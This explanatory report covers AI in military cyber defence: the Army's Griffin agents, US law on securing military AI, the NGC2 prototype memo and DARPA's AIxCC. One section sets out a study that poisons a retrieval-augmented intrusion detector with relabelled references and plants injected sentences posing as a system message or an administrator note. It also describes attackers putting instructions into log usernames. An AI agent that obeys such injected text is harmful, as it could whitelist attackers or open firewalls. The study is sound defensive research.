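In a hypothetical incident, a laptop in a supply office starts sending large amounts of data at 3 a.m. to a server it has never contacted before.

First, sensors on the network record which machines are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange, and a platform such as Gabriel Nimbus stores the records. Detection software then compares the laptop's behaviour with known attacks and with what is normal for that office, and raises an alarm if the behaviour looks suspicious. This step has to use little computing power because the software must check all the recorded activity.

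A language model can then explain the alarm. It gathers related records, finds that somebody logged in to the laptop from abroad an hour earlier, and writes a short summary. Next, a person or a program decides whether to ignore the alarm, block the server, or isolate the laptop, and a firewall or antivirus tool carries out the decision.

In the Army's current system, a soldier makes the decision, but under Griffin the agent could decide and act by itself when its confidence was above the threshold. A cautious administrator might let it block an unknown server for ten minutes but require a person's approval before it isolated a computer in a command post. The public accounts don't specify which of the seven commands, if any, would always need approval.

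### Why most alarms are false

The case for caution is partly arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a network has 1,000,000 events a day and 100 of them are hostile. The detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It would then raise 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,900). The probability that an alarm is real is

99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

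So a detector that seems nearly perfect is wrong about ten times out of eleven when it raises an alarm. This is because harmless cases far outnumber attacks, as in the search for poisoned pictures. Here the ratio is almost 10,000 to one. Even if the detector caught every attack, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

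If the system isolated a computer after every alarm, it would do so wrongly about 1,000 times a day. This might do more damage than many intruders would. An opponent could also easily exploit the system by sending suspicious-looking traffic so that the Army disconnects its own machines.

Human review avoids that, but at five minutes per alarm, reviewing 1,099 alarms a day would take about 92 hours, or the full working day of 11 or 12 analysts. An attack that takes only minutes could be over before an analyst looked at the alarm.

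A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. If a language model reviewed every alarm, keeping 95% of the real ones and wrongly keeping 5% of the false ones, about 94 real alarms and 50 false ones would remain, so roughly 65% would be real. That might be good enough to justify a short firewall block, but probably not shutting down a server. This improvement gives an attacker good reason to tamper with the second check.

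### An intrusion detector that looks up references

Apurba, Hasan and colleagues tested this kind of tampering on a detector they had built (*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, August 2026). The detector looks up similar past cases before it judges a piece of network traffic, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or simply retrieval. This lets the owner add new examples without retraining the model, and analysts can see which cases the answer was based on.

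The detector works on flows, each of which is a record of one exchange between two machines. It turns each flow into a line of text listing 17 features, such as duration and the number of packets sent. It then converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar lists. Using the embedding and a keyword search, it finds the five most similar flows in a library of 2,000 flows with known labels. A language model receives these five labeled flows and the new flow, and classifies the new one as benign or as one of nine kinds of attack.

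To poison this library, an attacker must be able to write to it, which is quite plausible because organisations fill such libraries partly from outside threat feeds and collections they share with others. In the poisoning attack, the researchers copied descriptions of real attacks, changed the labels to "benign" and put the copies back in the library. When a similar attack occurred, the search retrieved the false references because they closely resembled it. Earlier work that Apurba and colleagues cite found that this kind of attack almost always succeeded against undefended question-answering systems.

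The second attack was prompt injection. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is supposed to examine as one sequence of tokens, without the strict separation between commands and data that ordinary database software can enforce. Developers train models to prioritize the owner's instructions, which makes them less likely to follow other instructions but doesn't guarantee that they won't.

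The researchers added one sentence to a reference that the search had legitimately found. They tried five versions. One imitated a system message cancelling the earlier instructions, another was written as if by an administrator, and a third was an instruction to disregard earlier signs of an attack. The fourth was a polite statement that the security centre had already checked the flow. The fifth was hidden in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display.

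The detector's input in this experiment is numeric, so injected text could enter only through the library. An agent that reads ordinary logs is more exposed, because anyone on the internet can try to log in to a public server with a username of their choice, and the server records the failed attempt. If the username is an instruction to treat the attacker's address as safe, the agent reads that instruction in the log. Fooling an agent with tools can also do more harm than fooling a classifier, because the agent might open a firewall rather than just give a wrong label.

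### The defence and its results

The tested defence penalises references that look suspicious and moves them down the list, but doesn't delete them. It penalises a reference that isn't similar enough to the new flow, has a label that doesn't match its content, or contains wording typical of an injection.

The second check is aimed at the relabelled copies. For each of the ten labels, the defence calculates the average embedding of the clean references with that label. If a reference is closer to another label's average than to its own, the penalty is

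(d<sub>own</sub> − d<sub>min</sub>) / d<sub>own</sub>

where d<sub>own</sub> is the distance to the average for the reference's own label and d<sub>min</sub> is the shortest distance to any of the averages. (The published formula adds a tiny number to the denominator so that it can't be zero.) Suppose a reference labelled "benign" is at a distance of 0.8 from the benign average and 0.4 from the average for one type of attack. The penalty is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5. The defence adds up the penalties from all three checks, multiplies the sum by 0.3 and subtracts it from the reference's search score.

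The researchers used 499 test flows, about 50 for each label, and ran the experiment three times with different random choices. They measured the F1 score, again out of 100, for each label and averaged the ten results. In the table, a 1% share is 20 poisoned references and a 30% share is 600.

| Poisoned references, relative to library size | F1 without the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
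| 0% | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| 5% | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| 10% | 22.5 | 21.6 |
| 20% | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 30% | 16.7 | 15.4 |

The attack worked with or without the defence. At 1% and 5%, the detector's results with and without the defence differed by less than the variation between runs. From 10% upwards, the detector did slightly worse with the defence.

The paper's summary makes the defence look better, because it reports "recovery" of 100% at the lowest level of poisoning and 57% at the highest. Recovery means the defended score under attack divided by the undefended score with no attack. By the same measure, the detector with no defence "recovers" 62% at the highest level. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that the defended score can be lower than the undefended one, and suggest that the reordering pushes out useful clean references. When they switched the three checks on and off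 separately, the label check accounted for nearly all of the defence's effect under poisoning, which was to lower the score.

One or two poisoned references made no difference in a single run, presumably because the clean ones outvoted them.

Clean references also protected the detector against prompt injection. When one of the five references contained an injected sentence, the attack changed the answer in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases. When the detector looked up only one reference, and it contained the sentence, the attack succeeded in 35% to 55% of cases. The defence changes the order of the references, so it had no effect when there was only one. With five references, the defence lowered the F1 score for three of the five injected sentences. The largest drop, from 24.0 to 16.1, was for the administrator message.

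The low success rate with five references may not hold if an attacker can add 20 references to a library. The attacker could put the sentence in all of them and copy the flows they expect to use, so that several appear in the top five. The researchers didn't test poisoning and injection together.

### What the experiment can't settle

The attacker in this study didn't adapt to the defence. The relabelled copies kept their original embeddings, which is what the label check looks for. The researchers say an attacker who knew about the check might get past it by writing references whose embeddings were close to the benign average. They also calculated the averages before poisoning the library, which an army couldn't do if its library were already compromised.

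The filter for injected text had an even bigger advantage. Its eight example sentences paraphrased the five sentences used in the attack, and several of its search patterns matched the attack's exact wording, whereas a real opponent would choose different words.

GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and improve how it avoided detection. A defence that already fails against fixed attacks is unlikely to do better against attackers who adapt in this way.

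The detector was also poor to begin with. It scored 27.0 on the same 499 flows, while XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method without a language model, scored 67.8. The search was a large part of the problem. In a separate test on 200 flows, the five references included one with the right label only 19% of the time. Five references picked at random would have done so about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>), since each label had a tenth of the library. The search probably tended to return five near-copies of one another, because the library included synthetic examples made by blending real ones. A good detector might resist poisoning better, or its score might fall further.

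The language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, is small and several years old. Newer models may be better at ignoring injected instructions, but this experiment can't show by how much. The researchers also designed agents to write incident reports and respond to attacks, with a person able to override the response, but tested neither. The experiment therefore shows how tampering can change a label, but not how it changes an agent's actions, which is what the Army would most like to know.

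The study also does not provide a false-alarm rate for the calculation above. It reports a false-positive rate of 7.5% without poisoning, but that figure includes cases where the detector confused one kind of attack with another. Apurba and colleagues cite Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist who in 2000 described the problem of rare attacks and frequent false alarms. They recommend putting a more precise conventional detector in front of theirs.

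Running the language model only on the alarms would also save time. The system took about 1.9 seconds per flow on one modest graphics chip. At that rate, a million events would take 22 days, while the 1,099 alarms in the example would take 35 minutes. Processing only about one event in a thousand would lower the Army's token bill too.

Controlling who can add references is probably the more promising protection against poisoned ones. An army could require a digital signature on each reference, so that staff know where it came from, and have a person review new ones. Apurba and colleagues expect such measures to make the highest levels of poisoning unlikely in a well-run security centre. But they don't protect logs, because an intruder adds entries just by being on the network.

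### What AI does for defenders so far

GAO published its assessment of AI in cybersecurity on 20 November 2026, after interviews and a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. Defenders have used some form of AI for decades, and GAO found that generative AI now lets their scanning tools take account of newly discovered flaws and current network activity. These uses mostly help people see more and work faster. Experts told GAO that the tools are hard to adopt because of cost, poor data, a shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of fitting them into existing systems.

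GAO also points out that such tools lack accepted tests, which is a particular problem for Griffin. The Army wants IRON to tell real threats from false alarms "intelligently", but the Army would need to know how well each supplier's agents do this on the same traffic, including traffic designed to fool them. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also says that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them, and expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the near term.

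GAO lists 16 policy options without recommending any of them. One is to require human authorisation before an AI tool takes a consequential action. A stricter option applies to AI that can give different answers to the same input, as language models usually can. It would restrict the autonomous use of such AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it. An agent of this kind may pass a test once and fail it the next time, so a certifier would have to run each test many times. GAO also suggests keeping a fallback, such as fixed rules or manual procedures, for when the AI fails. Griffin's kill switch would make more sense with a fallback, because stopping the agents during an attack would otherwise leave the network with less protection.

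Some defences don't need agents. GAO describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and didn't require a second proof of identity at login.

Human authorisation is probably the best of these safeguards for now, but the retrieval experiment points to a weakness. The person who approves an action usually reads the AI's explanation of it, and if the model has relied on false references, the explanation will be wrong too. With 1,099 alarms a day, a new one would arrive every 79 seconds, and a tired analyst would soon approve whatever the summary recommended. Approval works better when the system asks for it rarely and shows the original network records next to the summary, so that the analyst can disagree.

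## What US law requires for securing military AI systems

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for military AI, which would cover both image detectors and agents like the Army's. The orders are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual military policy bill, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own practices, and section 1513 covers its contractors. Almost a year later, there is little public information about what the Pentagon has done to comply with either.

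### What the two sections require

Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must address seven named threats, standards for testing and monitoring, and staff training, among other things. The Pentagon also had to review its current practices and report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August. The report must assess the risks from AI software that staff use without permission and from models made by companies in "foreign countries of concern".

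Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host this AI to follow the framework. The requirements are stricter where theft or tampering could do more damage. For the most capable models, contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. But section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the new purchasing rules, according to Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The only fixed date was 16 June, when a progress update to Congress was due.

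The public record doesn't show whether the Pentagon met any of these deadlines. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, July 2026) listed the 16 June update as due but didn't say whether Congress had received it. Three weeks before the August report's deadline, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, described that report as still to come. The update and the report go to congressional committees, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them, so the Pentagon may have delivered them without announcing it. A department-wide policy would be harder to keep out of public view, though the Pentagon could restrict that too.

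The Pentagon has published a related instruction on software, which its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed on 31 August. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must approve any AI-written change to code critical to security or safety, and that development teams must record which models and important datasets they used. The instruction is mainly about writing software with AI, and Harper does not link it to section 1512.

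*Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November on plans to make AI a basic part of that training. Section 1512 is narrower, requiring staff to learn to find and reduce weaknesses specific to AI.

### The seven threats and their remedies

The law names the threats but lets the Pentagon choose the remedies. Most of the remedies below are standard practice in the software industry, and none of them provides complete protection.

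A serialization attack hides malicious code in the file that stores a model. One common format, Python's pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and these can include commands to run other code. An attacker can publish a model that works as advertised but also installs spyware when someone loads it. A safer format, such as safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of how to arrange them, so the file has no commands to run. However, the program that reads the file can still have flaws, and the weights themselves can be poisoned.

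Model tampering means changing a model, for example by altering some of its weights in storage. The usual protection uses a hash, a short number computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and the user recomputes the hash and checks the signature before loading the model. An attacker who alters the file can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the key.

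A valid signature shows who approved the model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was sound to begin with. A detector trained on poisoned pictures would still pass the check. The owner also has to test and sign the model again after every round of retraining, which would be a burden if the Army's agents retrain each time staff correct a mistake.

Supply-chain attacks come through parts the buyer gets from elsewhere, such as a dataset, a ready-made model, a software library or a chip. Buyers can keep an inventory of these parts, vet the suppliers and refuse unsigned files. An inventory helps the owner find every system that contains a known bad part, but it's less useful for discovering that a part is bad. For example, a record that a model was trained on a certain collection of web pages wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents among them, which was enough to compromise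 a model in the experiment by Anthropic and its British partners.

Data leakage can happen when an employee pastes a secret document into a public chatbot. The August instruction bars staff from entering non-public code and documentation into generative AI services that the Pentagon hasn't approved. It also calls for contracts that stop suppliers from training outside models on government data. Leakage can also happen inside the Pentagon, if a model learns from secret documents and then answers questions from people who aren't cleared to read them. A system can check a user's clearance before it opens a file, but it can't do the same for individual facts in a model's weights. The safest approach is to classify the whole model at the level of the most secret material it learned from, which means running more models and sharing less.

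A developer can defend against prompt injection by separating the model that reads untrusted documents from the program that acts on them. The model has no access to tools and fills in a fixed form with fields such as date, place and number of vehicles. The program sees only the form, so it never receives an instruction hidden in the document. An attacker can still try to make the model enter the wrong number of vehicles. The form also can't carry free text, which removes much of what makes language models useful.

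To prevent extraction, the owner can limit how many questions each user may ask, log the questions, and return only a label, because a confidence score would help an imitator. But an attacker with several accounts can spread the questions among them, and someone who recovers a crashed drone may not need to ask any, because the model's weights are on board.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction. Developers hire people to look for jailbreaks and add filters that check questions and answers. Testing can't prove that a model has no jailbreaks, and each new version needs testing again. A separate section of the act orders a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models. Basumallik and colleagues note that the standard isn't due until June 2027, and that assessments of major systems are due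 by January 2028. They add that "major" excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year, which could leave out some of the most powerful ones.

Section 1512's list omits two of the attacks that researchers have studied most, data poisoning and evasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) includes data poisoning in its summary of section 1512, but the statute mentions poisoning only in section 1513, as a supply-chain risk. Neither section names evasion, such as using a patch on a vehicle's roof to fool a detector. The patch doesn't tamper with the detector, steal anything or arrive through a supplier, and of the remedies above, only testing might stop it. Section 1512 introduces its list with "including", so the Pentagon is free to add evasion, but it could also write a policy that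 covers everything on the list without protecting the detectors that the Dutch and Korean researchers attacked.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Section 1513 explicitly covers model weights, source code and training data. Weights deserve special attention because anyone who steals them can run the model without the owner's filters, question limits or logs.

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model. The owner therefore also needs to restrict who can reach that computer and how much data can leave it. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a thief could copy over a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the copy would take about six months. The model could still send out roughly 30,000 tokens of text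 per second, enough for many users. A thief could copy the model faster by compressing the weights, and the limit wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

The hardest question about section 1513 is which copies of a model's weights it covers. In May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The copies on those networks should already have strong protection, but a company may also run the same weights in ordinary data centres for millions of customers, and a thief would target whichever copy was least secure. The law defines the protected technology as an AI system that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components", which could be read to include the commercial copies. Under that reading, companies would have to protect their commercial copies almost as if they were part of a military command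 system. Otherwise, the strictest security tier would apply only to the copies that are already hardest to steal.

Section 6601 of the same act also requires the NSA director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that these companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights, report a theft within 72 hours, and confirm at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. The Pentagon would learn of thefts sooner, but only if the companies noticed them.

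### The Army's "very high risk" prototype

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is a system the Army is building to give commanders and soldiers a shared, live picture of the battlefield. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract for the prototype, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025, three months before the act became law, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, harshly criticised the prototype's security in an internal memo.

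According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, any authorised user could access every application and all the data, whatever their clearance. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment, some of which may have turned out to be harmless. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an opponent was likely to get in and stay undetected. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes the memo's further complaint that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

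Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the team had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement and the memo could both be true, since a system made of secure parts can still let every user see everything in it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. Anduril and Garciga have a point, because a prototype review is meant to find serious flaws, but these flaws were basic and the prototype had already reached a field test.

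By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before use, and that the Army had turned away vendors who couldn't meet its security requirements. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that in one test, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it. These are the right kinds of repair, but the evidence for them comes from officials, and an outside assessment would be more convincing. The Army is confident enough to expand the system, and in October it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

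All the failures in the memo could occur in a system without AI. Someone who can read every file has no reason to extract secrets from a model by questioning it. Several remedies for AI attacks also depend on ordinary security. An owner can't spot extraction without logs, and a signature on a model gives little protection if any user can replace the program that checks it. For a system in the state that Chiulli described, fixing passwords, permissions and logs should come before work on jailbreaks.

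AI-specific attacks still matter. The reported findings come from an ordinary security review, which would miss a weakness to prompt injection unless somebody tested for it. Engineers know how to add logs and permissions, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection or evasion. As the Army deals with the ordinary failures, AI-specific attacks will probably make up a growing share of the remaining risk.

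The memo also suggests that the new law would have changed little in this case. Chiulli's office could already refuse to approve the prototype. Section 1512 requires standards for auditing and monitoring, which would cover the missing logs, but the Army knew it needed logs before Congress passed the law.

### How much speed to give up for security

Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to weigh the cost of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. As a simple model, suppose a security requirement costs C to carry out and delays an AI system by d months, and each month of use is worth V. It also lowers the probability of a theft by p, and a theft would cost L. The requirement is worth having if

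p × L > C + d × V

With invented figures of $20 million for C, two months for d, $50 million for V and $2 billion for L, the right side is $120 million, so the requirement would have to lower the chance of theft by at least six percentage points. Officials can estimate the costs on the right fairly well, but p and L are mostly guesses. Officials can therefore easily undervalue security, or justify almost any rule by assuming an enormous loss.

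The Pentagon's leaders have so far leaned towards speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment". They expect Congress will have to press the Pentagon to take the alignment risk seriously. President Trump also rejected a licensing regime for AI development in Executive Order 14409, signed in June.

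One argument for adopting AI quickly is that an army that waits a year for a secure tool may be using a worse one in the meantime, and old software has flaws too. In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed that the Pentagon aim to have new AI systems running on its platforms within 30 days of their public release. The text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, still requires security tests, including adversarial ones, but 30 days is a short time to complete them.

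The same dispute has already disrupted the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive data. Section 1513 says the AI framework should, as far as feasible, extend existing frameworks such as CMMC. Congress started CMMC in the act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, in which outside assessors were to confirm that contractors complied. For now, contractors mostly assess themselves, with some checks by the government.

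Small and medium-sized companies had complained about the cost. Davies said more than half of the over 1,100 responses to a Pentagon consultation supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies also argued that passing an inspection shows only that a company complied on that day, whereas security needs constant checking. This argument is especially strong for AI, because a developer may release several new versions before the next inspection.

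The assessors, who are paid for inspections, asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, also opposed loosening the standard. Some evidence supports their concern. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Justice Department reached settlements throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms in government contracts but had not done enough to comply.

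The developers of the most capable models are among the richest companies in the world, so the complaint about small companies doesn't apply to the strictest tier of section 1513. Their main burden would be delay. The Pentagon could therefore relax the rules for small parts suppliers and still require outside inspection for anyone who holds the weights of a leading model. Section 1513 allows this because its requirements are meant to fit the particular technology and task.

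### A proposed programme for reporting AI failures

Officials could weigh costs and benefits better if they knew how often military AI goes wrong. The House subcommittee's text for fiscal 2027 would create a central programme to collect this information. Units and contractors would have to promptly report AI incidents and exploitable weaknesses in AI systems.

The broad definition of an incident includes unintended harm, behaviour outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance in realistic conditions, and near misses that could have caused significant harm. It would cover one of the Army's agents wrongly cutting off a command post. The missing access controls in NGC2 might also count, since a reportable weakness can be in a "related component" of an AI system.

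A designated official would sort each report by whether it needs a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. In the most serious cases, the people responsible would have to write a plan to correct the problem, and the Pentagon would have to confirm that they had carried it out before anyone could continue using the system. The Pentagon could not punish people for reporting in good faith. Congress would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031, which would be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

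Protection from punishment is probably the most valuable part, because operators often know about near misses that nobody else would notice. The broad definition could cause trouble because language models make mistakes all the time. Units that reported every mistake would bury the important cases, while units left to use their own judgement might report very few. "Promptly" also sets no specific deadline, unlike the 72 hours in the Banks–Gillibrand bill. A central list of unrepaired weaknesses in military AI would be an excellent target for spies, so the programme would need better access controls than the NGC2 prototype had.

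The programme was not yet law in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the defence act on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators drew up from the House and Senate bills. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not resolved all their differences. Negotiators often rewrite or drop sections at this stage, so the bill Congress finally votes on may not include the subcommittee's wording from May.

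## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: systems that find and patch flaws on their own

When the Army reviewed its NGC2 prototype, three applications each had more than 200 suspected flaws that nobody had assessed. Such a backlog takes a long time to clear because somebody has to check whether each flaw is real, find its cause, change the code and make sure the change doesn't break anything. A cyber reasoning system is software that does all of this without human help. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, ran a competition for such systems called the AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC. In the final, the systems patched about two-thirds of the flaws the organisers had planted. But the scores depended heavily on which systems kept running, and a patch could pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

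### The final

Seven of the 42 original teams reached the final. The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the winners in August. The most detailed account, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), draws on the teams' code and the organisers' records. The systems ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams couldn't intervene. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models.

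The organisers set 48 scored challenges based on 24 open-source projects and planted 63 flaws in them, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They invented most of these flaws, using old ones as inspiration, so that a language model couldn't reproduce the answer from its training data. The smallest project, libexif, reads the data that cameras store with photographs and has 16,000 lines of code. The largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million.

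In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours to find it. In the other 32, they received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. They could also earn points for finding real flaws that nobody had planted.

In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, automatic systems also found and patched flaws, but they worked on compiled programs for a simplified, artificial computer and attacked one another's software. In AIxCC, each system worked separately on the source code of real software and could use language models, as *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains.

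A flaw counted only if some input could make the program fail when delivered through a harness, a small test program that passes input to one part of the project. So a flaw like Copy Fail would probably have earned nothing.

### How the scoring worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025) gave points for four kinds of submission:

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 |
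| Patch | 6 |
| Correct verdict on another tool's report of a possible flaw | 1 |
| Bundle that correctly links these | 7 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the points reflect how much of a developer's time each submission saves. A proof shows the developer that a problem exists, while a patch mostly solves it. Bundles made patches worth more, because linking a proof to its patch added half the value of both. At full value, a system earned 2 points for a flaw that it only proved and 12 for one that it proved, patched and linked. It lost as many points for a wrong link as it would have earned for a correct one.

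Speed also mattered. DARPA multiplied the value of each proof, patch or verdict by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

so an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. Finally, DARPA multiplied the system's total for each challenge by an accuracy multiplier:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>

where r is the share of the system's counted submissions that were correct. At 50% accuracy, the system loses 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6% of its points. At 40% it loses 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 13%. Both figures match the reductions that Zhang and colleagues give.

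Suppose a system has 12 hours for a challenge. It submits a proof after three hours, when τ is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, and earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. It submits a patch after six hours, when τ is 0.75, and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Linking the two adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375.

If the system also submits three patches that fix nothing, only three of its six submissions are correct, so the multiplier is 0.9375 and the score falls to 8.79. With 27 useless patches, r is 0.1 and the score falls to 3.22.

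The penalty is large for systems that submit almost anything, but very small for occasional guesses. One useless patch would lower the score in this example by only 0.04 points, while a correct patch for another flaw would add at least 3. Submitting a patch with little more than a 1% chance of being right would therefore raise the expected score. The organisers were lenient because they wanted teams to experiment, but a maintainer who received such patches would soon stop reading them.

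DARPA counted a patch as correct only if the program still built and passed its functional tests with the patch installed. The patch also had to stop every crash that any team's proofs, or the organisers' own, had caused through the same flaw. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this rewarded teams for fixing the underlying cause instead of blocking one particular input. People then reviewed the patches, and the rules banned tricks such as preventing a program from freeing memory twice by never letting it free any.

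### From source code to a crash

All seven systems used fuzzing, and most improved it with language models. Six teams had a model read the code and work out what input format the harness expected, so that the fuzzer could start from valid inputs. The models usually wrote Python scripts to generate these inputs, presumably because a script can calculate checksums and field lengths without mistakes. When the fuzzer got stuck, some systems had a model examine the check blocking it and write an input that would pass.

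Five teams also used language models to produce crashes more directly. Like Sheng and colleagues' system, their systems mostly listed suspicious places in the code and then wrote an input to trigger each suspected flaw. The agents that wrote the inputs could use tools such as a debugger or a record of which lines had run. Three teams split this job between an agent that got the program to reach the suspicious line and another that made it fail there.

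The two methods help each other. If a model's input reaches the right line without causing a crash, the fuzzer can try many small variations of it. The model can use the fuzzer's records to find parts of the code that no input has reached. If one of the fuzzer's inputs has already reached a suspicious line, the agent can start from that input and concentrate on causing the crash.

To find out what the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63 overall, but its success rate was 75% in C and only 17% in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated rules.

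Language models seem to be the main reason the teams' systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of these were in challenges where the system received a recent change to the code, which narrowed down where the model had to look. Another flaw was in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. The input that triggered the crash had to be a PDF containing a particular kind of form, a format that a model could learn from the source code.

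The systems had more trouble with flaws that required long calculations. One flaw in curl, a program for transferring data, lay behind AES encryption and another layer of encoding, and neither fuzzing nor the teams' systems found it. A model that works through these calculations by itself can make a small mistake at any step, so Zhang and colleagues suggest giving it tools to check its work.

### From a crash to a patch

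After finding a crash, a system had to work out the root cause, which could be far from the line where the program stopped. For example, one function may free memory too early, and another may crash much later when it tries to use that memory. Four teams had a separate component for finding the root cause. A language model then wrote a patch, using the crash report and a search of the project's code.

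The system rebuilt the program, ran the crashing input again and usually ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Most teams repeated the checks with more crashing inputs before submitting the patch. Two teams also briefly fuzzed some patched programs to see whether a slightly different input still caused a crash.

The last job was to remove duplicates. A fuzzer can produce hundreds of crashes from one flaw, and submitting a separate patch for each would lower the system's accuracy. But grouping crashes too broadly causes the system to miss flaws. Five planted flaws in Shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship, were in the same function and differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as one.

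*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how Team Atlanta used patches to sort the crashes. When a new crash arrived, the system ran the input that caused it on copies of the program it had already patched. If one of the patches stopped the crash, the system assumed the crash came from the flaw that patch had fixed. The system also checked whether each new patch could replace an older one.

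This method depends on the patches being correct. A bad patch that made a program reject every PDF would stop all crashes caused by PDFs, and the system would then throw away evidence of other flaws.

### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

The top three teams designed their systems very differently. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built Atlantis by combining as many useful methods as possible. It used several separate modules to find flaws and eight agents to patch them. If one method failed on a project, another might still work.

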